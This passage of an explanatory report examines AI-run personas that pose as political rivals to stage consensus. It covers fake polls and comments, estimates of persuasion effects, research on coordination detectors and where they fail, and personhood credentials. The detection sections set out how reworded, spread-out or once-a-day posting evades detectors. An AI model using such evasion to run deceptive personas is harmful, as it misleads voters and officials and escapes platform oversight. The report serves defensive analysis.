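Governments also use bridging systems. Officials in Taiwan, for example, have used Polis, an open-source tool, for public consultations. Participants vote on short statements written by other participants. The software groups people by how they vote, then highlights statements that all the groups tend to support. Its consensus score multiplies the groups' approval rates. Ignoring a small correction for low vote counts, a statement with 80% approval in one group and 20% in another scores 16%. If thirty false members raised approval in the second group to 50%, the score would be 40%.

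A town consultation on the bus tax might have only a few hundred participants, so thirty accounts would be a large share. The accounts would have to vote like members of the second group on most other statements, or the software might put them in a different group. The discussion that usually follows a consultation is a bigger protection. A council member who sees surprising agreement can ask residents about it, whereas Community Notes publishes notes without this step.

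Public comment processes are even less mechanical. US federal agencies must consider the substance of comments on proposed rules and don't treat them as votes, so a thousand copies of one argument should count for no more than one. People still submit fake comments in bulk. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal internet regulations were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million in favour of repeal, and a single college student produced about 7.7 million against it. Different people were behind the fakes on each side, so nobody was staging a consensus. A few dozen letters to a small-town council could matter more than those millions did, especially if a clerk tells the council that support came from both parties.

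### Polls with false respondents and polls with none

Opinion polls also count agreement across parties, since pollsters often report each party's answers separately. In a study published in 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI survey respondent that passed 99.8% of the attention checks researchers use to catch careless or automated answers. Because the 2024 presidential race was close, he estimated that between 10 and 52 false responses would have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the election.

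False respondents can distort the figures for one party even more easily. Suppose 500 residents answer an online poll about the bus tax, including 150 Republicans, of whom 60 support it. Thirty false Republicans who all support the tax would raise Republican support from 40% to 50%. If half of the original sample supported the tax, overall support would rise only from 50% to about 53%. Weighting the sample to match the town's party balance wouldn't correct this, because the false Republicans would still be a sixth of the Republicans. Polls that anyone can join are the most vulnerable. A pollster who draws names at random from a list of residents makes it much harder for an operator to add even one false respondent.

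In August 2026, a previously unknown firm called Median Strategies admitted that it had made up its poll results. *Fake polling from mysterious company highlights danger of unvetted election surveys* (Peoples, Thomson-DeVeaux and Sweet, 2026) identifies at least three such polls in three states. One put the Los Angeles mayor, Karen Bass, nearly 12 points ahead of a rival, and Bass cited it as evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum". The firm called the polls a "short-term social experiment" on how unverified polling spreads. According to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America*, a 21-year-old recent graduate later came forward as the person behind it. Neither report indicates that AI produced the numbers.

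A second firm, Wedgewood Polls, got fabricated polls into systems that automatically collect and average polls. *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) reports that The New York Times and several other poll aggregators used the firm's numbers, which also reached AI platforms' answers about 15 midterm races. The firm confessed in October after one aggregator, FiftyPlusOne, examined its raw data and asked for comment. Another aggregator, Decision Desk HQ, removed 17 Wedgewood polls.

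Like Community Notes, a polling average combines many apparently separate judgements into one number that people trust more than any single source. Its operators can protect it by asking for a new firm's raw data before including its polls. FiftyPlusOne asked Median for its data only after including it. Elections provide a later check on polls. Median had shown Francesca Hong leading David Crowley by 23 points in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, which Crowley won by half a point. If the bus company published an invented poll showing support in both parties and the council then approved the tax without a public vote, no election result would expose the poll.

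## How large the influence could be

A false poll or a published note may help the bus company, but a public vote still depends on how many residents change their minds. Nobody has measured that number for opposed personas, although researchers have measured most of its components for other kinds of political message. Those measurements are enough to make a rough estimate and see which components matter most.

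### A rough estimate

Start with the number of voters. Multiply it by the share the campaign reaches, the share of those people who pay attention, and the share of those who change their minds. Some will change back before they vote, so the last step is to multiply by the share of the change that lasts. For an electorate of 10 million, two sets of illustrative inputs give these results:

| Step | Low case | High case |
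|---|---|---|
| Reached | 5%, or 500,000 | 20%, or 2,000,000 |
| Pay attention | 20%, or 100,000 | 50%, or 1,000,000 |
| Change their minds | 2%, or 2,000 | 5%, or 50,000 |
| Still changed when they vote | A third, or about 670 | A third, or about 16,700 |

Before fading, the campaign changes 0.02% of the electorate in the low case and 0.5% in the high case. After fading, these figures fall to about 0.007% and 0.17%. Each input in the high case is at most four times its low-case value, but the result is 25 times as large because the inputs are multiplied together.

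### The Russian campaign on Twitter

The best evidence on a real campaign comes from Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*. The polling company YouGov interviewed 1,496 American Twitter users in April 2016 and again just before the presidential election, and afterwards asked them how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these users followed and identified those posted by accounts Twitter had linked to foreign influence campaigns.

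An estimated 32 million Americans had at least one of the Russian company's posts in their feeds in the eight months before the election. But just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. Strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump, had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents.

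Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more exposure had changed more between interviews. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in opinions on eight issues, in how far apart people thought the candidates were, or in votes. They estimate that exposure lowered the vote for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. They counted staying home only as one of several ways to desert a candidate, so the study is less informative about turnout alone.

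A null result like this one can exclude only effects that the study was large enough to detect. The top of the interval is 0.78% of Twitter users, or about 0.16% of all American adults, since about a fifth of them used Twitter. Each person who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so a change of that size would shift the margin by about a third of a percentage point. Trump won Wisconsin by 0.77 points, which the paper calls his closest win. Michigan was closer, but Hillary Clinton's easiest route to the presidency required both states and Pennsylvania, so Wisconsin is still the right comparison. If Twitter users in Wisconsin were like those elsewhere, the Russian posts on Twitter very probably didn't decide the election.

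The study can't rule out effects as large as those in the rough estimate. The top of its interval, 0.16% of adults, almost equals the lasting effect in the high case. With the same design, researchers would need about 6,400 people for an 80% chance of detecting the effect in the high case, and about four million for the low case. The results on issues are also imprecise. For 17 of 18 measures, Eady and colleagues could rule out only effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30, that would be six points, and few political messages move people that far.

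There are other reasons for caution. Nobody assigned the Russian posts at random, and the people who had most of them in their feeds could hardly have moved further towards Trump. Undecided voters might have reacted differently. The researchers knew which posts appeared in a feed but not which ones people read, and they didn't study Facebook or the hacked emails that Russia released. Because the company mostly kept its rival audiences apart, the study is poor evidence about what happens when people see rivals agree.

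### How far recent campaigns have spread

AI companies now rate many of the campaigns they disrupt on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure from the Brookings Institution. Content in Category One stays in one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The ratings below come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent threat reports, including OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

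| Campaign | What investigators saw | Category | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese posts on tariffs and technology | Little or no engagement, on X alone | One | OpenAI |
| LKM's 70 news sites | Little engagement with most articles | Two | Anthropic |
| Malaysian election platform | About 1,000 accounts on X, with no sign of spread to real communities | Two | Anthropic |
| International Burke Institute | Low views on most posts, but Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low Three | OpenAI |
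| Rybar, a Russian network | Large existing audiences on Telegram and X | High Three | OpenAI |
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | Single-digit engagement on Facebook, but articles in regional news outlets | Low Four | OpenAI |
| Russian campaign in Africa under an invented scholar's name | Facebook pages with 3,000 followers at most, but articles on mainstream news sites | Low Four | OpenAI |
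| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Daily FM broadcasts, which local news outlets also carried | Four | Anthropic |

The campaigns that spread furthest did so through newspapers and radio, while their own social media pages did badly. The Rybar case helps explain why. One of its operators had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and six X accounts posted one each. The most popular tweet, posted by an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while the least popular, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. OpenAI concluded from this that audience size mattered more than the use of AI.

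These ratings measure how far content travelled, so a campaign could reach Category Four without persuading anyone. They may also understate what an uninterrupted campaign could do, because AI companies sometimes close an operator's accounts before the campaign finds an audience. But operators also exaggerate. The Malaysian platform's own dashboards recorded millions of likes and views for one official, but Anthropic couldn't verify those figures, and the platform's users could order additional artificial views.

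### Better inputs

The 32 million Americans who might have seen a Russian post in 2016 were about 13% of adults. A reach of 5% to 20% of adults is a reasonable estimate for one of the largest campaigns ever documented, if a single post in someone's feed counts as reach. If it takes repeated exposure to influence people, a better guide is the 10% of Twitter users who received nearly all of the exposure, about 2% of adults. Most of the AI campaigns in the table probably reached far less than 5% of any national electorate.

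Attention is harder to measure. After the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025, Iranian accounts drew an estimated 224 million views and over 126,000 engagements, according to *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. That is about one like, reply or share for every 1,800 views. Many people read posts without responding, so actual attention lies somewhere between the two figures. In Berinsky's experiment on the death-panel rumour, only about half of the participants passed both attention checks, even though they had agreed to take a survey, so 50% is probably too high for people scrolling through a feed.

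The share who change their minds is also likely to be below 5%. Eady and colleagues cite research in which Facebook advertisements and campaign videos changed vote choice by about 0.7 percentage points. Newspapers that endorsed an unexpected candidate swayed up to 3% of their readers, but those readers knew the paper well. AI systems have shifted opinions more in long conversations, but those results are average shifts on a 100-point scale, and a resident whose support for the bus tax rises from 30 to 40 would still vote against it.

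It is fair to assume that a third of the change lasts after conversations with AI, since the trials that followed people for several weeks found that roughly that much remained. That fraction may be too high for a post that someone reads once.

The table below applies these better numbers to two campaigns in an electorate of 10 million. One reaches 10,000 people, about as many as follow one of the Burke Institute's smaller Telegram channels. The other reaches the same share of the electorate as the Russian company did in 2016.

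| Step | Small campaign | Campaign with the Russian company's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | 10,000 | 1,300,000 |
| Pay attention | 20%, or 2,000 | 50%, or 650,000 |
| Change their minds | 0.7%, or 14 | 3%, or 19,500 |
| Still changed when they vote | About 5 | 6,500, or 0.065% of the electorate |

The 0.7% used for the small campaign already includes people who ignored the advertisements, so the attention step discounts for them twice. Leaving out that step would raise the final number from 5 people to 23. Even with generous assumptions about attention and persuasion, the larger campaign's figure is well under half of the original high case.

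### What opposed personas add

All of these figures are total effects, which compare a campaign with no campaign. A company that runs only progressive accounts would also change some minds. The threat from opposed personas is only how much more Walt and Renee achieve together than two personas from one camp would have.

Two progressive personas could persuade fewer people than Walt and Renee, who come from opposite camps. Suppose that half of the attentive readers are conservative and half are progressive, and that each persona persuades 5% of readers from its own camp, as in the high case. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT lost 28% of its persuasive effect when people had read a strong warning that it was biased against their party. If a persona loses the same share of its effect on readers from the other camp, it persuades only 3.6% of them. Two progressive personas would then persuade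 an average of 4.3% of all attentive readers, while Walt and Renee would persuade 5% because each camp would hear from its own persona. Out of a million attentive readers, the difference is 7,000 people.

| Scenario | Total effect | Extra effect of opposed personas | Extra effect that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low case | 2,000 | 280 | About 90 |
| High case | 50,000 | 7,000 | About 2,300 |
| The Russian company's reach | 19,500 | 2,730 | About 900 |

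On these assumptions, the extra effect is 14% of the total, and even in the high case the part that lasts is about 0.02% of the electorate. The 14% could be too low or too high. In the newspaper study, unexpected endorsements moved readers at least three times as far as expected ones. If that held for personas, two thirds of the total would be extra. But Kim and colleagues found that an unexpected party label gave a chatbot no detectable advantage in changing opinions, so the extra effect could also be zero.

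The calculation also leaves out the effect of the agreement itself, which is supposed to make the pair persuasive. Agreement can influence only people who see both endorsements. If 20% of voters see Walt's post, 20% see Renee's and the two audiences overlap only by chance, then 4% see both, which is 400,000 people rather than the 2 million who see each post. If half of them notice the agreement and it persuades a further 1%, the pair gains another 2,000 people before the effect fades. That 1% is a guess, and the experiment by Flores and colleagues gives no reason to raise it, because a plan from both parties drew no more support than one from a person's own party.

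The extra effect could even be negative. If most progressives already support the bus tax, the company needs to persuade conservatives, and two conservative personas might persuade more of them than one conservative and one progressive would.

### The case for larger effects

Researchers disagree about whether influence operations work at all, partly because they measure different things. In October 2026, DiResta still considered their effect on public opinion an open question. One study of a Russian propaganda site gives some reason for that doubt. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, the site produced more material on a wider range of topics after it began using AI, but in a survey of 880 American adults, its AI-generated articles were only about as persuasive as its earlier ones.

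People who expect larger effects point out that some votes are very close. In the high case, 16,700 lasting changes would shift the margin by about a third of a percentage point if everyone voted, enough to reverse a few real elections. The extra effect of opposed personas would be only about 0.05 points. An operator also has to choose its target months ahead, before it can know which votes will be that close.

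The accounts can sway a larger share of voters in a small forum. Suppose the town has 5,000 voters and 2,000 of them read the discussion group. If half pay attention and 5% of those change their minds, the accounts persuade 50 people, and about 17 remain persuaded on voting day. That is 0.3% of the town's voters, twice the share in the high case for a national campaign. Readers are also much more likely to see both endorsements. By the same 14% rule, though, using one conservative and one progressive persona instead of two progressives accounts for only about two of those 17 people. The fake Facebook pages in Argentina and Africa struggled because they started with no followers. The bus company avoids that problem by joining an existing group, but the members are neighbours who can ask where Walt lives.

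An account that lasts for years can also build an audience that a new one lacks. In 2016, 1% of the Russian accounts produced 89% of the Russian content in people's feeds, but Eady and colleagues found no detectable effect from these successful personas. Long-lived accounts are also uncommon. The operators of a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi wrote in a status report that platforms had removed almost 200 of their accounts within days. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement pasted the report into ChatGPT, and OpenAI found only faint traces of the campaign online.

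Real people with large followings can make up for weak accounts. By election day in 2016, 75% to 80% of exposure to foreign influence accounts came through retweets, mostly by ordinary users. Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the false stories about President Zelenskyy, goes further by using influencers to introduce its stories. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) describes an operation that spread false stories in a similar way and did not rely mainly on building fake personas with social influence. Its success is therefore evidence for a rival method. An operator needs a persona like Walt less if they can hire a popular local radio host.

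AI chatbots are a newer way for a story to gain credibility. In October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. This doesn't seem typical of chatbots. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia, and were better than search engines at not spreading them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Neither report covers false impressions of agreement, and a chatbot that checks facts well might still say the bus tax has support from both sides if public posts suggest it does.

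The remaining argument is that officials and journalists take online discussion for public opinion. If so, it matters much less how many voters change their minds, because influencing three council members may be enough to change a decision. There is good evidence that false material reaches such people. ScienceBlog reports that members of Congress were among the tens of thousands who reshared a false story about Zelenskyy buying yachts, and Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) says that Vice President JD Vance repeated one of Storm-1516's claims. In an interview for Georgetown McCourt School's *Full Spectrum Propaganda Explained*, DiResta describes Russian state-linked outlets that quoted tweets from fake journalists created by Russian troll factories.

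Linvill's team found that the Zelenskyy stories made up 8% of conversation, which also supports this argument, but this measure has limits. Warren told Jackson and Hendrix that the team mainly counted posts containing certain words, so a post mocking a story would count as much as one from someone who believed it. The team also chose well-documented stories, which may have spread further than the campaign's failures.

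None of this shows that an official changed a decision, because politicians often repeat stories that suit what they already wanted to do. Researchers could test the argument directly by comparing council members' beliefs about local opinion with a random-sample poll of residents, before and after a burst of online support. Nobody appears to have done this for a campaign that used opposed personas. Until someone does, the estimates for voters can't put a limit on what Walt and Renee might achieve with a council.

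## Detecting accounts that share an operator but not a viewpoint

A council that suspected one operator of running both Walt and Renee would have trouble proving it, because the two have argued all year. Schroeder and colleagues note that detection generally depends on finding activity so similar that independent people would be unlikely to produce it. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) spells out the underlying assumption that legitimate users are each somewhat unique in what they do online. Opposed personas differ by design, so they can pass a test for similarity more easily than a crowd of accounts with one opinion.

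### How coordination detectors work

Much of the research follows the method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020), which has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour that would be suspicious if several accounts shared it, such as posting the same images.
2. Connect each account to the images, links or hashtags it has posted.
3. Connect the accounts to each other, with stronger ties between those that have more in common.
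4. Look for clusters of strongly tied accounts.

Posting the same content can connect two accounts that have never interacted, but the connection may be innocent, since many people post a popular meme. To give such connections less weight, Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, adapt a formula for measuring collaboration between scientists. If n accounts post the same link, each pair of them scores 1/(n − 1). If only two accounts post a link, they score 1, but if 101 accounts post a popular news story, each pair scores 0.01. The score also shrinks as the time between the two posts grows. A pair therefore gets a high total by repeatedly posting the same obscure things at about the same time.

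Many other methods count a match only if both posts fall within a fixed period. *Setting the clock* (2026) explains that the length of this period determines whether similar behaviour counts as coordination or coincidence. Renee endorsed the bus tax a week after Walt did. A limit of a few hours would miss the connection, but a limit of a week would also match many unrelated people in the town.

### What disagreement hides

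These methods suit campaigns with one message. Before the 2024 US election, *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) identified 34 highly coordinated accounts that promoted conservative content and the Republican candidate. Many had nearly identical profile pictures and biographies. The methods are less suited to Walt and Renee, who have different hashtags, links, friends and vocabulary. Both eventually post about the bus tax, but so do many other accounts, so the shared topic does little to link them.

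According to *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026), influence campaigns often use several groups of accounts that barely overlap and follow different strategies, presumably to avoid detection. If a larger operation ran twenty conservative and twenty progressive accounts, investigators might find both groups and mistake them for separate operations.

The bus company's operation is also very small. A discussion group with 2,000 members contains about two million possible pairs, so a one-in-a-million coincidence will occur in about two of them. Walt and Renee would have to be extraordinarily alike to stand out.

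Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, worked out how the size of a group affects the chance of finding it. For each pair of accounts, they calculate a p-value, the probability that two people acting independently would act on the same items so close together. The strength of a group's signal, μ, is the average of −ln(p) − 1 across its pairs, which is zero for independent accounts. For a fairly small group of k accounts among n, no test is reliable if μ is below about

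√(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)).

Among 2,000 accounts, this limit is about 0.39 for a group of 50 and 1.09 for a group of 10. Below the limit, the chance of a false alarm and the chance of a miss add up to at least 34%, whatever method an investigator uses. The formula is an approximation and doesn't apply to a single pair, but it shows why accounts in a small group must be much more similar to be detected.

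Combining evidence from four kinds of activity should halve the limit if an operation leaves equally strong and independent traces in each. The gain was smaller in real data because different members of an operation tended to coordinate in different ways.

### Signals that don't depend on opinion

Two accounts with one owner may share a device, an internet address or a creation date even if they express opposite political views. Anthropic used this kind of evidence to connect LKM's fake news sites, which took different sides for different audiences. LKM had registered the sites' domains within a ten-week period and hosted them all on the same infrastructure. Most of the sites' commenting accounts were also created in the same two months.

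Neighbours and outside researchers can't see which devices or internet addresses an account uses, and operators can vary both. The Malaysian election platform regularly changed the internet addresses of its thousand accounts, and an operator with only two accounts has much less to keep separate.

An account's habits are also largely independent of its politics. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne et al., 2026) turns each account's history into a string of symbols, with one for a post, another for a reply and dots for long pauses. It then divides the string into segments and measures how much each differs from what came before. The data included campaigns aimed at 32 countries and a network of 1,140 bots that used ChatGPT. Accounts in the same campaign changed their behaviour in very similar ways, and classifiers trained on these patterns identified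 coordinated accounts with good accuracy.

If one program runs both Walt and Renee, it might give them similar habits even though they disagree. But in some campaigns, including one in Uganda, the accounts' activity patterns differed little from those of ordinary users. Some campaigns also employ real people, as the bus company could.

Connections between accounts can also provide evidence. *Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media* (2023) suggests that accounts with similar network positions may be coordinating even if their posts share nothing. *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours* (2020) describes a detector that uses only the accounts' activity, not their language or profiles. In data on Russian interference, coordinated accounts influenced each other more than other accounts did, and that influence faded faster. Both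 approaches could in principle connect a conservative persona to a progressive one, but any two residents who follow town politics closely will also reply to many of the same people.

Writing style is more useful for identifying a language model than for identifying an operator. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) had six models analyse political statements, then trained a classifier to recognise four of them and label the others as unknown. On statements it had never seen, the classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.978, where 1 would mean it missed nothing and flagged nothing wrongly. These were formal analyses written to the same instructions, so posts by a gun owner and a tenant might be harder to match. Even if Walt's and Renee's posts did come from the same model, that wouldn't show they share an operator, because unrelated neighbours might use the same model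 to edit their own posts.

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms could monitor "narrative-alignment drifts". For opposed personas, this might mean looking for two accounts that disagree about nearly everything, adopt the same position on one proposal within weeks of each other, and then go on disagreeing about the rest. Any agreement an operator stages will leave this pattern, but so will a real agreement between opponents. No published study appears to have tested whether software can tell the two apart.

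### How well detectors do in tests

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) ran one of the most controlled recent tests. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 Telegram channels that covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran. They added campaigns of 5 to 20 invented channels to a copy of the data, so they knew which channels a detector should find. Each day, a language model wrote ten ordinary posts for each invented channel in the style of a real one, plus either one or four posts promoting the campaign's claim.

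The table shows results for campaigns of ten channels. Each score is the probability that a detector ranks a campaign channel above a real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how many campaign channels were among the ten that the meaning detector ranked as most suspicious.

| Campaign | Identical text | Timing | Similar words | Similar meaning | Correct in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
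| Same text, posted together | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Reworded, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Each channel in its own voice, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Own voice, vaguer claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 3% |

Detectors that looked for identical text or close timing missed posts that were reworded and spread out. Comparing the meaning of posts still worked when each channel promoted the claim four times a day, but not when each did so once a day. Walt endorses the tax only once. The detector also compared only posts made within six hours of each other, so it would not have linked his endorsement to Renee's.

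Of these tests, the campaigns in which each channel used its own voice come closest to testing opposed personas. The invented channels borrowed their styles from real ones with a range of political outlooks, but they all promoted the same claim from the start, so Antonakaki and Ioannidis didn't test rivals who came to agree.

Detection may get harder as more people use AI to write. When the researchers replaced the ordinary channels with AI agents too, every detector failed. The one that compared meanings scored only about 0.6. The agents' posts were so alike that the whole network resembled a campaign.

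Real operations are also difficult to recover in full. Iannucci and colleagues tested their statistical method on 26 known influence operations, using seven kinds of activity. Its best median F1 score was 0.62, for accounts that reposted the same posts, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. But the researchers had set the number of accounts to look for, which an investigator wouldn't know. They also found unusually dense clusters in nearly all the data, even where the cluster wasn't the operation, so a dense cluster is poor evidence that somebody is running the accounts in it.

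No published test appears to report how accurately a detector finds accounts that pose as rivals and then converge. The known operations are a biased sample because investigators had already caught them. Iannucci and colleagues found that simple models of chance distinguished the accounts in these operations best, which suggests the accounts weren't hiding their timing very carefully.

### What an AI company can see

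An AI company may have better evidence than a social media platform, because platforms usually see an operation only after it starts posting, while Anthropic can sometimes see an operator planning it and writing the material. If the bus company used one account to write both Walt's complaints about taxes and Renee's complaints about rent, the AI company would have both in its records. This is how Anthropic discovered that a single user was writing posts for both supporters and opponents of the Iranian government.

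Writing for both sides doesn't prove deception. Novelists and debate coaches do it, and in an experiment, Kim and colleagues had one model speak for both American parties. Anthropic relies on public research, news reports and data from other companies to find out what happened to the text after it was written.

An operator who uses several accounts or several companies' models makes the pattern harder to see. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Companies can partly make up for this by sharing information. For example, Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after a tip from OpenAI.

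None of this helps if the operator runs an open model privately, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did on a single graphics processor to produce their test campaigns. The platform then has to find the accounts from their behaviour.

### Whether people notice an AI in the conversation

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can tell that they are talking to an AI. The researchers put 786 people into groups of three to work on a survival exercise, a moral dilemma or a film plot over ten minutes of text chat. Nobody told the participants that their teammates might include AI agents instructed to be either supportive or contrarian.

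Afterwards, participants identified 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but they also mistook 28% of the human ones for AI. Their d′, which is zero when people can't tell the two apart, was 0.117, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.257. In groups with two humans and one agent, d′ was close to zero for both supportive and contrarian agents. Participants who knew more about AI did no better.

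A statistical model trained on the conversations identified the AI teammate in 95% of groups with one agent, when guessing would have been right a third of the time. The agents used fewer function words, such as "the" and "of", and had a more positive tone. Participants instead tended to suspect teammates who seemed fast, fluent or scripted, and these impressions had little to do with who was human. The statistical model's accuracy may not carry over to other agents, since Yan and colleagues tested it on conversations with agents of the same design as those in its training data.

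Walt's neighbours could be better at spotting an AI than people who had ten minutes and no warning, because they have had a year to get suspicious and some may know that fake accounts exist. But spotting an AI is different from spotting a shared operator. A bus company employee could write both accounts by hand, and an honest resident who struggles with English might have an AI write every post. The experiment also gave all agents in a group the same attitude, so no group included two agents who disagreed.

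### Why most accusations would be wrong

Suppose a platform checks 10,000 clusters of politically mixed accounts that have come to agree on something. Ten of the clusters each have a single operator, and the other 9,990 are genuine. The platform's detector catches 90% of the operator-run clusters and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones.

It finds 9 of the 10 operators. It also flags 2% of 9,990 genuine clusters, or about 200. Only 9 of about 209 flags are right, which is about 4%. The detector is wrong so often because honest clusters are so much more common, and reducing its false alarms helps a great deal:

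| Genuine clusters wrongly flagged | False accusations | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 90% |

Current detectors could do far worse on quiet campaigns. To catch 80% of the channels in the hardest Telegram test, Antonakaki and Ioannidis had to accept false flags on 16.6% of real channels. On a platform with 10 operators and about 10,000 genuine clusters, a detector with those rates would find 8 of the operators and wrongly flag about 1,660 genuine clusters, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be right.

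Investigators can improve these odds by adding a second check that is wrong in different cases. Suppose they examine the devices and internet addresses behind the 209 flagged clusters, and this check also catches 90% of operators and wrongly flags 2% of genuine groups. About 8 operator-run clusters and 4 genuine ones would still be flagged, so two thirds of the flags would be correct. A second comparison of wording would help much less, because an honest coalition with shared talking points could be wrongly flagged both times.

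Ordinary tests may hide this problem. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that bot detectors often look better than they are because researchers choose the comparison accounts at random. It recommends comparing bots with real people who post as often. A fair test for opposed personas would compare them with real opponents who have reached an agreement, such as the town's taxpayers' association and its bus riders' union.

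Those two groups would look suspicious. They might announce their support on the same day, work from one fact sheet and ask their members to share the same link. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that even without a plan, people can act alike because they share an identity or follow the same viral trend. Walt and Renee post a week apart and never share a link, so they would look more independent to many detectors than the real alliance.

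Detectors may also falsely accuse some political groups more often than others. In the hardest Telegram test, the detector wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran and its allies, 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some of these groups had only a few channels, so the figures are rough. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that channels that repeated the same sources as each other were most at risk. In the town, the residents most at risk could be those who get all their news from one party's newsletter.

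People whom a campaign has persuaded risk being wrongly flagged too. In the simulation, the detector's false positives often included AI agents that had picked up a campaign's claim and repeated it. A neighbour who was convinced by Walt's argument about the road and passed it on could be accused of being another of the company's accounts.

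## What platforms, AI companies and lawmakers can do

Detection can lead to false accusations, so defences that don't depend on identifying fake accounts are useful. A limit of one account per person, for example, would apply equally to Walt, Renee and everyone they argue with. A defence can stop neighbours from believing the personas are real, stop them from thinking the two are independent, keep the posts from reaching people, or expose the operator. Many of the platforms' existing checks test whether an account is human, which mainly affects whether neighbours believe the persona is real, but the deception depends just as much on Walt and Renee seeming to be two people who made up their own minds.

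### Proving that an account belongs to one person

A personhood credential is a digital certificate that lets people prove they are human without giving their names. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, set two requirements for it. An issuer, such as a government office, gives each person at most one credential. And nobody can use the credential to connect what its holder does on different websites, even if the issuer and the websites share their records. One way to meet both requirements works like this:

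1. A resident shows the issuer a passport or other evidence that she exists and hasn't already enrolled. The issuer puts a credential on her phone.
2. When she joins the town's discussion group, the phone combines a secret in the credential with the group's name to produce a code. The same credential always produces the same code for that group, but an unrelated code for any other site.
3. The phone sends the code with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the code comes from a valid credential without revealing which one.
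4. The group checks whether it already has an account with that code. If it does, it refuses to open another.

A resident who posts under a nickname for fear of her employer could then prove that she is a real person, which is hard to do now. A bus company employee who had opened Walt's account couldn't use the same credential to open Renee's, or to come back under a new name if the group suspended Walt.

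A credential requirement would hinder large operations most. The platform that ran about a thousand fake accounts in Malaysia would have needed about a thousand credentials. An operator who wanted a Walt and a Renee in each of five hundred towns on one platform would also need a thousand.

A single pair is much harder to prevent. Two employees with one credential each can truthfully prove that they are two people while posting whatever the company writes. Even one employee may be enough. Adler and colleagues want people to have a choice of issuers, so that no single institution controls who can take part online, but someone could then get a credential from each. Porcelli (2026) shows in *Clear Human Web* that the maximum number of identities a person can have on a site is the sum of what each accepted issuer allows. If the discussion group accepts three issuers and each allows one identity,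 a single employee can be Walt, Renee and a third neighbour. The group could accept only one issuer, but that would give the issuer the power that Adler and colleagues want to avoid.

### When real people rent out their accounts

Idena, a blockchain network launched in August 2019, tried to give every human being one account and one vote. Every one to three weeks, all its members had to log in at the same moment and solve six picture puzzles in two minutes. Because everyone took the test at once, hardly anyone could take it for several accounts. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024) report in *Compressed to 0* that the test kept bots out throughout the period they studied, which ended in May 2022.

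But it didn't keep the accounts independent. Organisers whom the researchers call "puppeteers" paid people to pass the test and hand over the secret keys to their accounts. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of all accounts, and three of them controlled about 19%. Idena had tried to discourage sales by locking up a fifth of each account's earnings. A seller could withdraw that money after a sale and destroy the account's verified status, which made it risky to buy an account outright. But a puppeteer could keep paying the same person to take each test.

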